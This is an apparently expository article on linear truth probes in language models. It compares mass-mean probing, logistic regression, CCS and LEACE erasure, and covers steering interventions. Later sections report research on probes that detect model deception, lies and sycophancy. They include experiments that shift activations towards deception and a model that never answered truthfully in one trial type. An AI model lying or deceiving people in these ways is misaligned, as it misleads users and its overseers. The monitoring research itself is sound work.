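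Marks and Tegmark also explain the correction as whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the remaining variation equal in all directions. Whitening multiplies every activation by W = Σ^(−1/2). In the example, W shrinks activations by a factor of about 1.4 along (1, 1), where they vary a lot, and stretches them by about 3.2 along (1, −1), where they vary little. Since θᵀΣ⁻¹x equals (Wθ) · (Wx), the corrected score is the ordinary mass-mean score in the whitened coordinates.

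Under certain conditions, the corrected probe and logistic regression find the same direction. Suppose that true activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m, that false ones follow a Gaussian with mean −m and the same covariance Σ, and that the two classes are equally common. The logarithm of the odds that x is true is then

½(x + m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + m) − ½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) = 2mᵀΣ⁻¹x

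The terms quadratic in x cancel because both classes have the same Σ. The difference of means is θ = 2m, so the log-odds equal θᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the sigmoid turns them into the exact probability that x is true. With unlimited data, logistic regression minimizes its loss by outputting these same probabilities. Marks and Tegmark prove this match by first whitening both distributions. The theorem doesn't cover the plain probe σ(θ · x), so that probe's scores may not be meaningful as probabilities, though they are useful for ranking statements.

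The correction can make a large difference. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B one instruction in the system prompt and a conflicting one from the user, then used its activations to predict which one it would follow. At each method's best layer, the plain difference of means reached 81% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), logistic regression 92%, and the corrected probe 97%. A classifier given only a description of the prompt, such as which two instructions were in conflict, reached 80% without using the activations, so the plain difference of means did hardly better.

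The three directions also differed widely. Averaged across layers, the cosine similarity was 0.02 between the plain and corrected directions, 0.07 between the plain direction and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected direction and logistic regression. Under the theorem's conditions, the last figure would be 1, so these data and fitting procedures were far from meeting them.

Two probes with a low cosine similarity can still score statements alike, however, if they differ mainly along directions in which the activations barely vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on several kinds of true and false text in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each on the others' data. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that weights each direction by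 how much the test data vary along it explained 98%. This weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

Elsewhere, the difference of means and logistic regression give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between the two of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model for compassion. For honesty they were 0.94 and 0.80, and the lowest figure came from the case where the two classes overlapped most. The fitting procedure can also affect how similar the directions are. If logistic regression starts from θ = 0 on balanced data, every statement initially scores 0.5, and the first step of gradient descent is exactly along the difference of means. Stopping early or heavily penalising long vectors keeps the result close to that direction.

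### Why the correction can hurt on new data

Marks and Tegmark use the covariance correction only when training and test statements come from the same dataset. For any other test set, they use the plain direction. The correction adapts the probe to features that vary in the training data, and a different dataset may vary in other ways.

In the example, suppose a new dataset doesn't vary in z but varies in another feature along (0, 1). True statements now have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The plain direction (2, 0) scores every true statement 2 and every false one −2. The tilted direction (1, −1) scores both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) 0, although one is true and the other false. The tilt that removed the influence of z has made the probe sensitive to the new feature.

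This favours mass-mean probing for transfer, but only if its direction is close to the truth direction. If z varied in the new data as it did in the old, the tilted direction would still be better.

### When another feature follows truth

The plain direction recovered t in the example because z was unrelated to truth. Now suppose that z agrees with y in three cases out of four, so that 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones are about Europe. The average of z is ½ among true statements and −½ among false ones, which gives

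μ⁺ = t + ½f = (1.5, 0.5) and μ⁻ = −t − ½f = (−1.5, −0.5)

θ = 2t + f = (3, 1)

The direction now partly reflects whether a statement is about Europe. The true statement about somewhere else, at (0, −1), scores −1, and the false one about Europe, at (0, 1), scores 1. The probe is wrong whenever z and y differ, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as if it checked only whether a statement was about Europe.

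Logistic regression can avoid this leak. The widest-margin separator depends on where the points are, not on how many statements share each point, so it remains (1, −1). The covariance correction, with 0.1 added to the variances as before, gives a direction proportional to (9, −7), which also classifies all four points correctly. But if z always agreed with y, the only activations would be (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and all three methods would point along (2, 1), because no method can separate two features that always agree in the training data.

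Changing the data can separate them. Suppose that in a second dataset z agrees with y in only one case out of four. The difference of means for that dataset is 2t − f, or (1, −1). Pooling equal numbers of statements from the two datasets gives the average of 2t + f and 2t − f, which is 2t. The f term cancels without the researcher having to measure z or know what it is.

Training on statements together with their opposites helps separate truth from features that correlate with it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. True statements that place a city in a country pair closely associated names, and false ones usually don't. Adding "not" reverses this pattern, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" pairs closely associated names but is false. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" can similarly reverse comparisons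 of numbers.

The cancellation is exact only if the correlation is equally strong in both datasets and the datasets contribute equally. With twice as many statements from the first dataset, a third of the leak would remain. Features that have the same relation to truth in both datasets do not cancel. For example, "most people believe this" would usually correlate with truth in both plain and negated statements.

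Plots of the activations fit this account. Marks and Tegmark used PCA to find the direction along which each dataset separated into true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, as they would if the most salient feature reversed between them. In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated in the same direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements mostly grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

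At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false city statements was at right angles to the direction separating their negations. A mixture of truth and association would produce this. If truth contributes a vector a to both datasets and association contributes b to one and −b to the other, the datasets separate along a + b and a − b, which are at right angles when a and b have the same length. The two directions were opposed in earlier layers and aligned in later ones, so truth seems to become more salient than association in later layers.

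Such leaks also affect logistic regression in practice. Poulis and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for plain city statements and tested it on negated ones. With activations from layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. With activations from the middle layers, it ranked them correctly.

### The curated datasets

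Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that applies across topics and sentence forms. They built several datasets, each with a fixed template and topic, and tested whether a probe fitted on one dataset worked on the others.

The city statements follow the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and use cities with more than 500,000 people. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, most statements naming a country with many large cities, such as China, would have been true, and a probe could have succeeded by recognising the country's name.

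The vocabulary statements say what a Spanish word means in English. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The number comparisons use every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which makes 1,980 statements with "larger" and 1,980 with "smaller". The city and vocabulary statements also have negated versions.

Two more sets join pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For "and", Marks and Tegmark made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that both halves are true in 50% of cases. If each half were true 50% of the time, only 25% of the "and" statements would be true. For "or", they made each half true about 29% of the time, so that 50% of those statements are also true.

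Three datasets from earlier research provided a harder test: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 general claims written by a version of GPT-3, and 31,960 statements of factual associations. The statements in these datasets are more varied, but some are ambiguous or badly formed. For example, one general claim labelled true is that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable.

### Transfer in LLaMA-2

The experiments used the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on city statements alone, on city statements with their negations, on "larger than" comparisons alone, and on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together. As a control, they also trained probes on text with likely and unlikely endings. They tested each probe on all the true-or-false datasets. To test a probe on the dataset it was trained on, they held back 20% of that dataset. CCS requires pairs,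 so they fitted it only on training data that contained opposite statements, such as a city statement and its negation.

The clearest evidence of a shared direction comes from probes trained on number comparisons. In the 13B and 70B models, mass-mean, logistic regression and CCS probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements all classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy. The number comparisons and vocabulary statements share almost no words and require different knowledge, so a feature specific to numbers can't explain the result, but it could still come from a general feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

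Mass-mean probing was less accurate than logistic regression and CCS in the 7B model, but about as accurate in the two larger models. One explanation is that truth is more salient in the larger models, so other features would influence the averages less.

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on the other datasets. For cities, most of the improvement came from the negated vocabulary statements, so the probes may just have learned to handle "not". The number comparisons are stronger evidence for the cancellation argument, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, even though nearly all of the test sets had a very different structure and contained neither phrase.

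In LLaMA-2-70B, mass-mean probing performed poorly when trained on city statements and their negations, even though it did well when trained on both kinds of number comparison. This result goes against the argument, and Marks and Tegmark report it as unexplained. Cancelling one feature evidently does not guarantee that the remaining direction is the one shared with other datasets.

### Comparisons on newer models

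Later work supports the claim that mass-mean probing is competitive with trained probes, but not that it is generally better. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that logistic regression was more accurate when the test data came from the same dataset or a related one, while mass-mean probing was slightly better on new kinds of task, where both reached roughly 70% accuracy. This fits the idea that optimisation adapts a probe more closely to its training data, which helps unless the test data differ too much from it.

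Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The four were mass-mean probing, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin directly, and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC exceeded 0.5, a low threshold, since random guessing gives 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between the four types were negligible.

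Bao and colleagues also checked whether probes could find a truth direction in a model that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and tested the probes on statements about animals. Mass-mean probing had an AUROC of 0.58, and the other three probes had between 0.50 and 0.52. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. The directions the probes find therefore depend on what the model learned in training.

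When probes have to detect something other than factual truth, the result of the comparison depends on what that is. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, including false denials of knowledge. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

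| Test | Mass-mean | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 500 concepts (Wu and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Deception, new datasets (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| High-stakes situations, new dataset (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Four kinds of lie (Moustafa and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Bajwa and Poesio tried several ways of combining the activations of different tokens, and their figures are for the best version of each method. On sycophancy, which the table leaves out, a mass-mean probe on the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.88 on a new topic. They chose the layers by how well mass-mean probing performed, so the comparison slightly favours that method.

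In every row, the difference between the two methods is small compared with the differences between tests. Both methods averaged below chance on the four kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues also fitted a separate probe on labelled examples from each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. It averaged 0.93, so the activations contained usable information about the lies that probes trained on other kinds of deception didn't detect.

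To choose a probe for Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues compared how well the difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis transferred between types of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. They chose logistic regression with a very light penalty on the length of θ. Their training statements were more varied than the single templates that Marks and Tegmark used, which may leave an optimiser fewer accidental features to fit.

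Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) judged mass-mean probing more harshly in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, a study of 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. To let the mass-mean probe abstain, they combined it with a statistical procedure that labels a statement "neither" unless exactly one of "true" and "false" is plausible. The probe still confidently labelled many of the invented statements true or false, and it transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word definitions.

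Two other probes trained only on true and false statements failed in similar ways, while probes trained on all three classes did much better. The test partly explains this gap, because the mass-mean probe was trained without examples of the third class. But the difference between two averages also defines only one axis, and the method does not ensure that statements the model knows nothing about fall near the middle of that axis.

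## Three tests of a direction: classifying, erasing and changing the answer

Accuracy on new statements is only one way to judge a direction, and "the truth direction" can mean at least three things. It can be the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, the direction whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to tell them apart, or the direction along which an activation must move for the model to treat a false statement as true.

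Schouten and Bloem distinguish separating directions from shifting directions. A separating direction n puts the two texts of a contrast pair on opposite sides of a boundary. A shifting direction t leads from one text's activation to the other's, so that x⁺ = x⁻ + αt for some number α.

The directions n and t differ in the four-point example used for mass-mean probing, where true statements lie at (2, 1) and (0, −1) and false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Turning a false statement into a true one moves its activation from (0, 1) to (2, 1) if the statement is about Europe, and from (−2, −1) to (0, −1) if it is about elsewhere. Both steps are (2, 0), so t is (1, 0). A boundary equally far from both members of each pair must pass through the midpoints of these steps, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The direction n is at right angles to this boundary, so it is (1, −1). If the Europe feature were at right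 angles to truth, n and t would be the same.

The best direction to remove can differ from both. Suppose again that whether a statement is about Europe matches whether it is true in three cases out of four, so the difference of means is (3, 1). Removing (1, 0) would leave the second entry, which shows whether a statement is about Europe and therefore still predicts truth 75% of the time, whereas removing (3, 1) makes the average true and false activations equal.

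| What the direction does | Europe unrelated to truth | Europe agrees with truth three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Makes the class averages equal when removed | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Turns a false statement into its true counterpart | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The eigenvalue method that Schouten and Bloem proposed in place of CCS cannot distinguish n from t. To find n, it looks for the direction with the lowest 2E[XY], where a pair's projections X and Y cancel most when added. The matching search for t looks for the direction with the highest −2E[XY], where the projections grow most when subtracted. Both searches therefore return the same direction. In the four-point example, it is about (1, −0.62), which lies between (1, 0) and (1, −1). This direction classifies all four statements correctly, but moving along it would still make a statement less European.

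### Twenty probes at right angles

Many directions can classify well. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Untrained random probes had already classified well, which suggested that an accurate direction need not be special.

Roger then fitted CCS 20 times in a row, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes, especially on UnifiedQA. Combinations of these directions often classify well too, so Roger estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, rather than the one to three Burns had hoped for.

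Burns replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared whether the 20 probes sorted statements differently. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many boundaries will fit between them.

An example from the discussion under Roger's post shows how this could happen. Suppose each activation has 20 entries, which are all 1 for a true statement and all −1 for a false one. Each entry alone is a perfect probe, and the 20 probe directions are at right angles to one another, but they all give the same answers.

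The accuracies Roger reported limit how often the real probes can disagree. When fitted on all datasets together, the first UnifiedQA probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%, so they can differ on at most 17% of the questions. This limit doesn't apply to the questions CCS was meant for, which people can't answer, so two probes could agree on nearly everything a researcher can check and still differ on those.

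Ying and colleagues found that training with labels still leaves several accurate directions. They trained a series of probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, each on several kinds of truth at once, and removed each probe's direction from the activations before training the next. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each was accurate on every kind of truth.

Some of Roger's other results favour CCS. A single probe fitted on all datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. On datasets where CCS was accurate, different starting points also led to similar directions, so the search does not pick at random among the candidate directions.

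However, the probes that had a worse CCS loss than a constant answer on held-out questions had overfitted. They often called both texts in a held-out pair true or both false, but they still classified well because they were usually more confident about the right answer.

The accuracy of CCS on GPT-J also depended on how the text ended. A full stop after the answer made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. Logistic regression was unaffected, and so was CCS on UnifiedQA. Using activations from eight layers earlier made CCS on GPT-J more robust. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly keeps the information needed to predict the next token, and that after such an addition this information has less to do with whether the answer was right.

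### Removing the difference of means

Removing a direction means subtracting from each activation its projection onto that direction. Roger removed the direction given by the difference between the average true and false activations, then refitted the probes. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Removing the direction CCS had found reduced the accuracy of new CCS probes on UnifiedQA only from 92% to 91%.

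*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why the difference of means is so effective. It proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the two classes have the same average activation. This holds for the logistic regression loss and other convex losses.

Equal averages are enough because any linear score then has the same average in both classes. Spreading scores out around their average cannot lower a convex loss. For example, two true statements with scores of 2 and −2 before the sigmoid have an average logistic loss of 1.13, while two with scores of 0 have an average loss of 0.69. A constant guess that gives every statement the shared average score is therefore at least as good as any linear predictor.

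In the four-point example, where Europe is unrelated to truth, removing the mean-difference direction (1, 0) moves the true statements to (0, 1) and (0, −1). It moves the false ones to the same two points, so nothing distinguishes the classes.

Removing the separating direction (1, −1) leaves only positions along (1, 1). The true statements end up at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the false ones at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A threshold just below (1.5, 1.5) still classifies three of the four correctly, so the direction that classified all four perfectly is the less effective one to remove. The difference is larger with 20 redundant entries, because removing one entry leaves 19 perfect probes, while removing (1, 1, …, 1) leaves none.

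Burns thought the result suggested that the model had only one truth-like feature in practice. He proposed sorting statements by their CCS answers and taking the difference of means between the groups, which might give a better direction without labels. But commenters on Roger's post pointed out that the result comes more from linear algebra than from language models, and Roger agreed that nothing in it was specific to neural networks. The theorem holds for any labels, so the model need not use a direction that erases truth in this sense.

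The theorem also concerns loss, not accuracy, and accuracy can stay above 50% even when true and false statements have the same average score. This happens in the case where Europe agrees with truth three times in four and (3, 1) is removed. Along the remaining direction, (1, −3), 75% of true statements score −1 and the rest score 3, while 75% of false statements score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are zero, but calling every negative score "true" would be right 75% of the time. Roger's drop to about 50% was therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorem.

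*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that after such an erasure, a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance, and nonlinear predictors may recover the concept completely.

The LEACE method, which Belrose and colleagues introduced with the theorem, erases a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes and centred data it comes to

x′ = x − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

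where δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The method measures each activation along Σ⁻¹δ and makes the change along δ. In the original four-point example, it measures along (1, −1) and subtracts along (1, 0). This takes away exactly the (1, 0) or (−1, 0) that truth contributed, and the average squared change is half as large as with plain removal. LEACE thus uses the separating direction to find out how much truth to remove and the difference of means to remove it.

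The information erased depends on the statements used to calculate δ. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth from some kinds of statement, such as definitions or logical inferences. Probes trained on another kind then fell to chance accuracy on those statements, but still worked perfectly on the kind they were trained on.

### Finding where to intervene

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark therefore changed activations during the model's computation and measured the effect on its answer. To find which activations to change, they used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

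Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt with two city statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They made a second version with Toronto in place of Chicago, so that the last statement became true. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the Toronto version and store the activation of every token at every layer.
2. Run the Chicago version, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same token and layer.
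3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
4. Repeat for every token and layer.

In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first group, at the name of the city, probably represents the city. The second, at the end of the prompt, already contains the model's answer, since decoding these activations directly gives words such as "true". The third is at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this group summarized whether the statement was true, so they used it for both probing and intervention.

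Patching alone cannot confirm this, because the copied activation carries every difference between the Toronto and Chicago runs, including how closely the model associates each city with Canada. A better test is to shift the activation along a single direction.

### The normalised indirect effect

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples about the meaning of Spanish words, then a new statement to judge. They added a probe's direction θ at the statement's last word and full stop to make false statements look true, and subtracted it to make true ones look false. They scaled every θ so that, according to the probe itself, adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one:

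p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺)

For the mass-mean probe, θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻. In the four-point example, adding θ moves each false statement onto its true counterpart. Scaling the separating direction in the same way gives (1, −1). Adding this vector moves the false statement about Europe from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which doesn't correspond to any statement.

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the experiment on LLaMA-2-13B and describes adding the vector at two positions in each of layers 8 to 14. The seven shifts at each position add up to seven times the gap between the classes, although later layers may counteract some of this. A large effect therefore does not show that a shift of one gap is enough to change the answer.

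The effect on the answer is measured by PD, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Let PD⁻ be its value for false statements, PD⁺ its value for true statements, and PD* its value for false statements after the shift. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD⁻ were −0.6 and PD⁺ were 0.4, a shift that raised the value for false statements to 0.25 would have an NIE of (0.25 + 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the shift has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that after the shift the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently, on average, as it does true ones. For the opposite change, the true and false values swap roles.

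The statements in the test were all about Spanish vocabulary, while the directions came from other datasets.

| Data for the direction | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
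| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
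| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Mass-mean probing had the largest effect in every comparison on the 13B model, often by a wide margin. With city statements and their negations, its false-to-true effect was 0.85, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS. All three had similar accuracy on the vocabulary statements, so accuracy did not predict these differences in effect.

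Mass-mean probing has a smaller advantage in the 70B model. Logistic regression had a larger effect in changing the answer from true to false with both sets of city data (0.99 against 0.89, and 1.00 against 0.95). Nearly all the true-to-false effects are close to 1 when the direction came from true and false statements, so they do little to distinguish the methods. From false to true, mass-mean probing still led each time, though by only 0.03 with plain city statements.

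Adding opposite statements to the data helped with cities but not with number comparisons. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements reduced the mass-mean effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probe more accurate on the same vocabulary statements. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cancelling other features brings a direction closer to the one the model uses.

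### Why likely text works too

The last two rows of the table come from text that is neither true nor false. Its last token is either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely, according to the original LLaMA-13B. Probes trained on this text classify true and false statements poorly overall. Yet its mass-mean direction had a false-to-true effect of 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, close to the 0.77 from city statements and far above the 0.26 from both kinds of number comparison.

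Marks and Tegmark point to a possible reason. On the vocabulary statements, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a direction that makes a statement seem more likely might also make it seem true. They still list the reason for the result as an open question.

A theorem from EleutherAI helps explain why the mass-mean version works so much better than the one from logistic regression. Suppose the model decides between TRUE and FALSE using a linear score β · x + α. Adding δ, the difference of means for some set of labels, to x changes the score by β · δ, which is the difference between the score's averages on the two classes. If the score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, this difference must be positive, by the same averaging argument that applies to erasure.

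The labels don't have to match what the model uses. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text will raise the model's truth score as long as that score is higher, on average, for likely text. EleutherAI also proved that the difference of means is the best choice in the worst case, when all we know about the model's score is that it predicts the labels better than a constant does.

The direction found by logistic regression has no such guarantee. In the four-point example, a score with β = (1, 2) averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Adding the mean difference (2, 0) raises the score by 2, as intended, but adding (1, −1), the direction that separates the classes perfectly, lowers it by 1.

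This explanation is only partial, because a real model's later layers do not compute a single linear score. Still, it suggests that mass-mean probing should tend to do well in such tests for any concept that correlates with the one the model uses. A high NIE in the table therefore shows that the model's answer depends on something along that direction, but not that the direction represents truth.

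Intervening on negated vocabulary statements would be more informative, because the correlation between truth and probability there is −0.89. Making a statement seem more probable should therefore push the answer towards FALSE, while making it seem true should still push it towards TRUE.

### Interventions on newer models

Bayat Makou and colleagues closely reproduced the original mass-mean effects on LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about cities and their negations. They obtained 0.88 from false to true and 0.98 from true to false, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in 2023. Their classification results varied more, with accuracy differing by up to 10.5 percentage points. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that, in other models, shifting along mass-mean directions switched the true-or-false label in almost all cases, except in Qwen, where it worked fully on only one dataset.

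The strongest evidence that probing and intervening call for different directions comes from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026). They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness and sentiment. They used the covariance-corrected mass-mean direction and varied λ, the number added to each variance, rather than comparing two fixed probes. Raising λ moves the direction towards the plain difference of means.

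They also compared directions using shifts that disturbed the model equally, because a stronger shift changes more of what the model does. They measured the disturbance by how much each shift changed the model's next-token predictions after unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

The best probes used a λ close to the average variance and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Interventions worked best with a λ at least ten times higher. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the difference of means' effect on how strongly the models preferred the true answer to the best false one. No direction between these two was clearly better for interventions than the difference of means.

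For sentiment, the best probe was about as effective as the difference of means, and some intermediate directions were 27% to 56% better. Most of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the same kind of text they intervened on. The truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, TruthfulQA, so the truthfulness result is weaker evidence about transfer to new topics than the 2023 table.

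Ying and colleagues also found that a direction can classify well without improving the model's answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but the direction that classified every kind well slightly reduced performance. Both came from trained probes, so the difference between mass-mean probing and logistic regression can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that a model may encode a general truth direction without using it to produce truthful answers.

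A large enough push in any direction might change an answer, so these experiments need controls. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares a learned direction for correctness with random and orthogonal ones in Qwen2-7B. Moving from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way had an effect of 9.1 percentage points along the learned direction and less than 1 point along each of the others. In five more models, the effects were also specific to the learned direction, though modest.

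Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a different control, which measures how much a shift raises the probability of the correct words beyond its effect on unrelated words. They call it the normalised interaction effect, which has the same initials as Marks and Tegmark's measure but quantifies something different.

A perfect probe can also have no visible effect on the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that recovered truth without error from a model that never answered truthfully in one type of trial. Adding the direction in increasing amounts, up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, produced no consistent change. This does not rule out an effect from adding larger amounts.

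Even when an intervention works, it may change only how the model judges a text. Bajwa and Poesio asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the assistant in an honest transcript had been deceptive, and shifted the transcript's activations towards deception. When the transcripts resembled the training data, a shift of two class gaps had an NIE of 1.53 along the mass-mean direction and 0.13 along the logistic regression direction. The mass-mean NIE was 0.35 on role-playing dialogues, which differed more from the training data, and 0.05 on a third set of dialogues.

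They then let the model write its own replies under the same kind of shift. On both sets of new dialogues, another model's ratings of how deceptive the replies were changed by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy, the mass-mean direction was erratic, and a probe that learned which tokens to attend to gave a better direction. The 2023 experiment measured only the model's judgements, because it had the model label given statements TRUE or FALSE and never asked it to write its own.

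## Telling truth apart from likelihood, negation and context

A direction can classify statements well, and even change a model's TRUE or FALSE answers, without representing truth. It may track another property that usually accompanies truth, such as how probable the text is. To tell the two apart, researchers look for statements that have one property but not the other.

### Likely text

Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations may well reflect how probable a statement is. In the data from Marks and Tegmark, true statements are often also more probable. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. A probe trained only on such statements could do well just by detecting likely text.

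Adding "not" to the statements changes the correlation between likelihood and truth to −0.63. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that ending makes the statement false. A probe that tracks likelihood should therefore get most negated statements wrong.

To tell truth apart from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark tested probes trained on likely and unlikely text. One text with a likely ending is a market report on knitwear that stops at "the latent demand outlook for". The probes were accurate on plain Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and probability correlate strongly. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where the correlation is negative.

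The models must therefore represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is. A particular truth direction could still mix truth with likelihood and classify negated statements correctly, as long as truth contributes more to the score.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, repeated the control with Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted one mass-mean probe on layer-12 activations for likely and unlikely text, and another on "centroids", vectors that describe how part of a network responds to an activation. Each entry of a centroid is the amount by which the sum of the layer's feed-forward outputs would change, per unit of change, if the matching input entry changed slightly.

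The centroid probe transferred better than the other probe from likely text to the true-or-false datasets. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the action of outputting a truthful statement. But neither probe had any truth labels, and a simpler explanation for the gains on plain statements is that the centroid probe is better at detecting likely text. That would also make it better at classifying true statements in datasets where true statements tend to be more probable. Only gains on negated statements would count against this explanation.

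### Two directions for plain and negated statements

Like likelihood, the close association between "Paris" and "France" reverses its correlation with truth when a statement is negated. Marks and Tegmark used this reversal to explain why statements and their opposites separated along opposite, perpendicular or shared directions, depending on the layer and model size.

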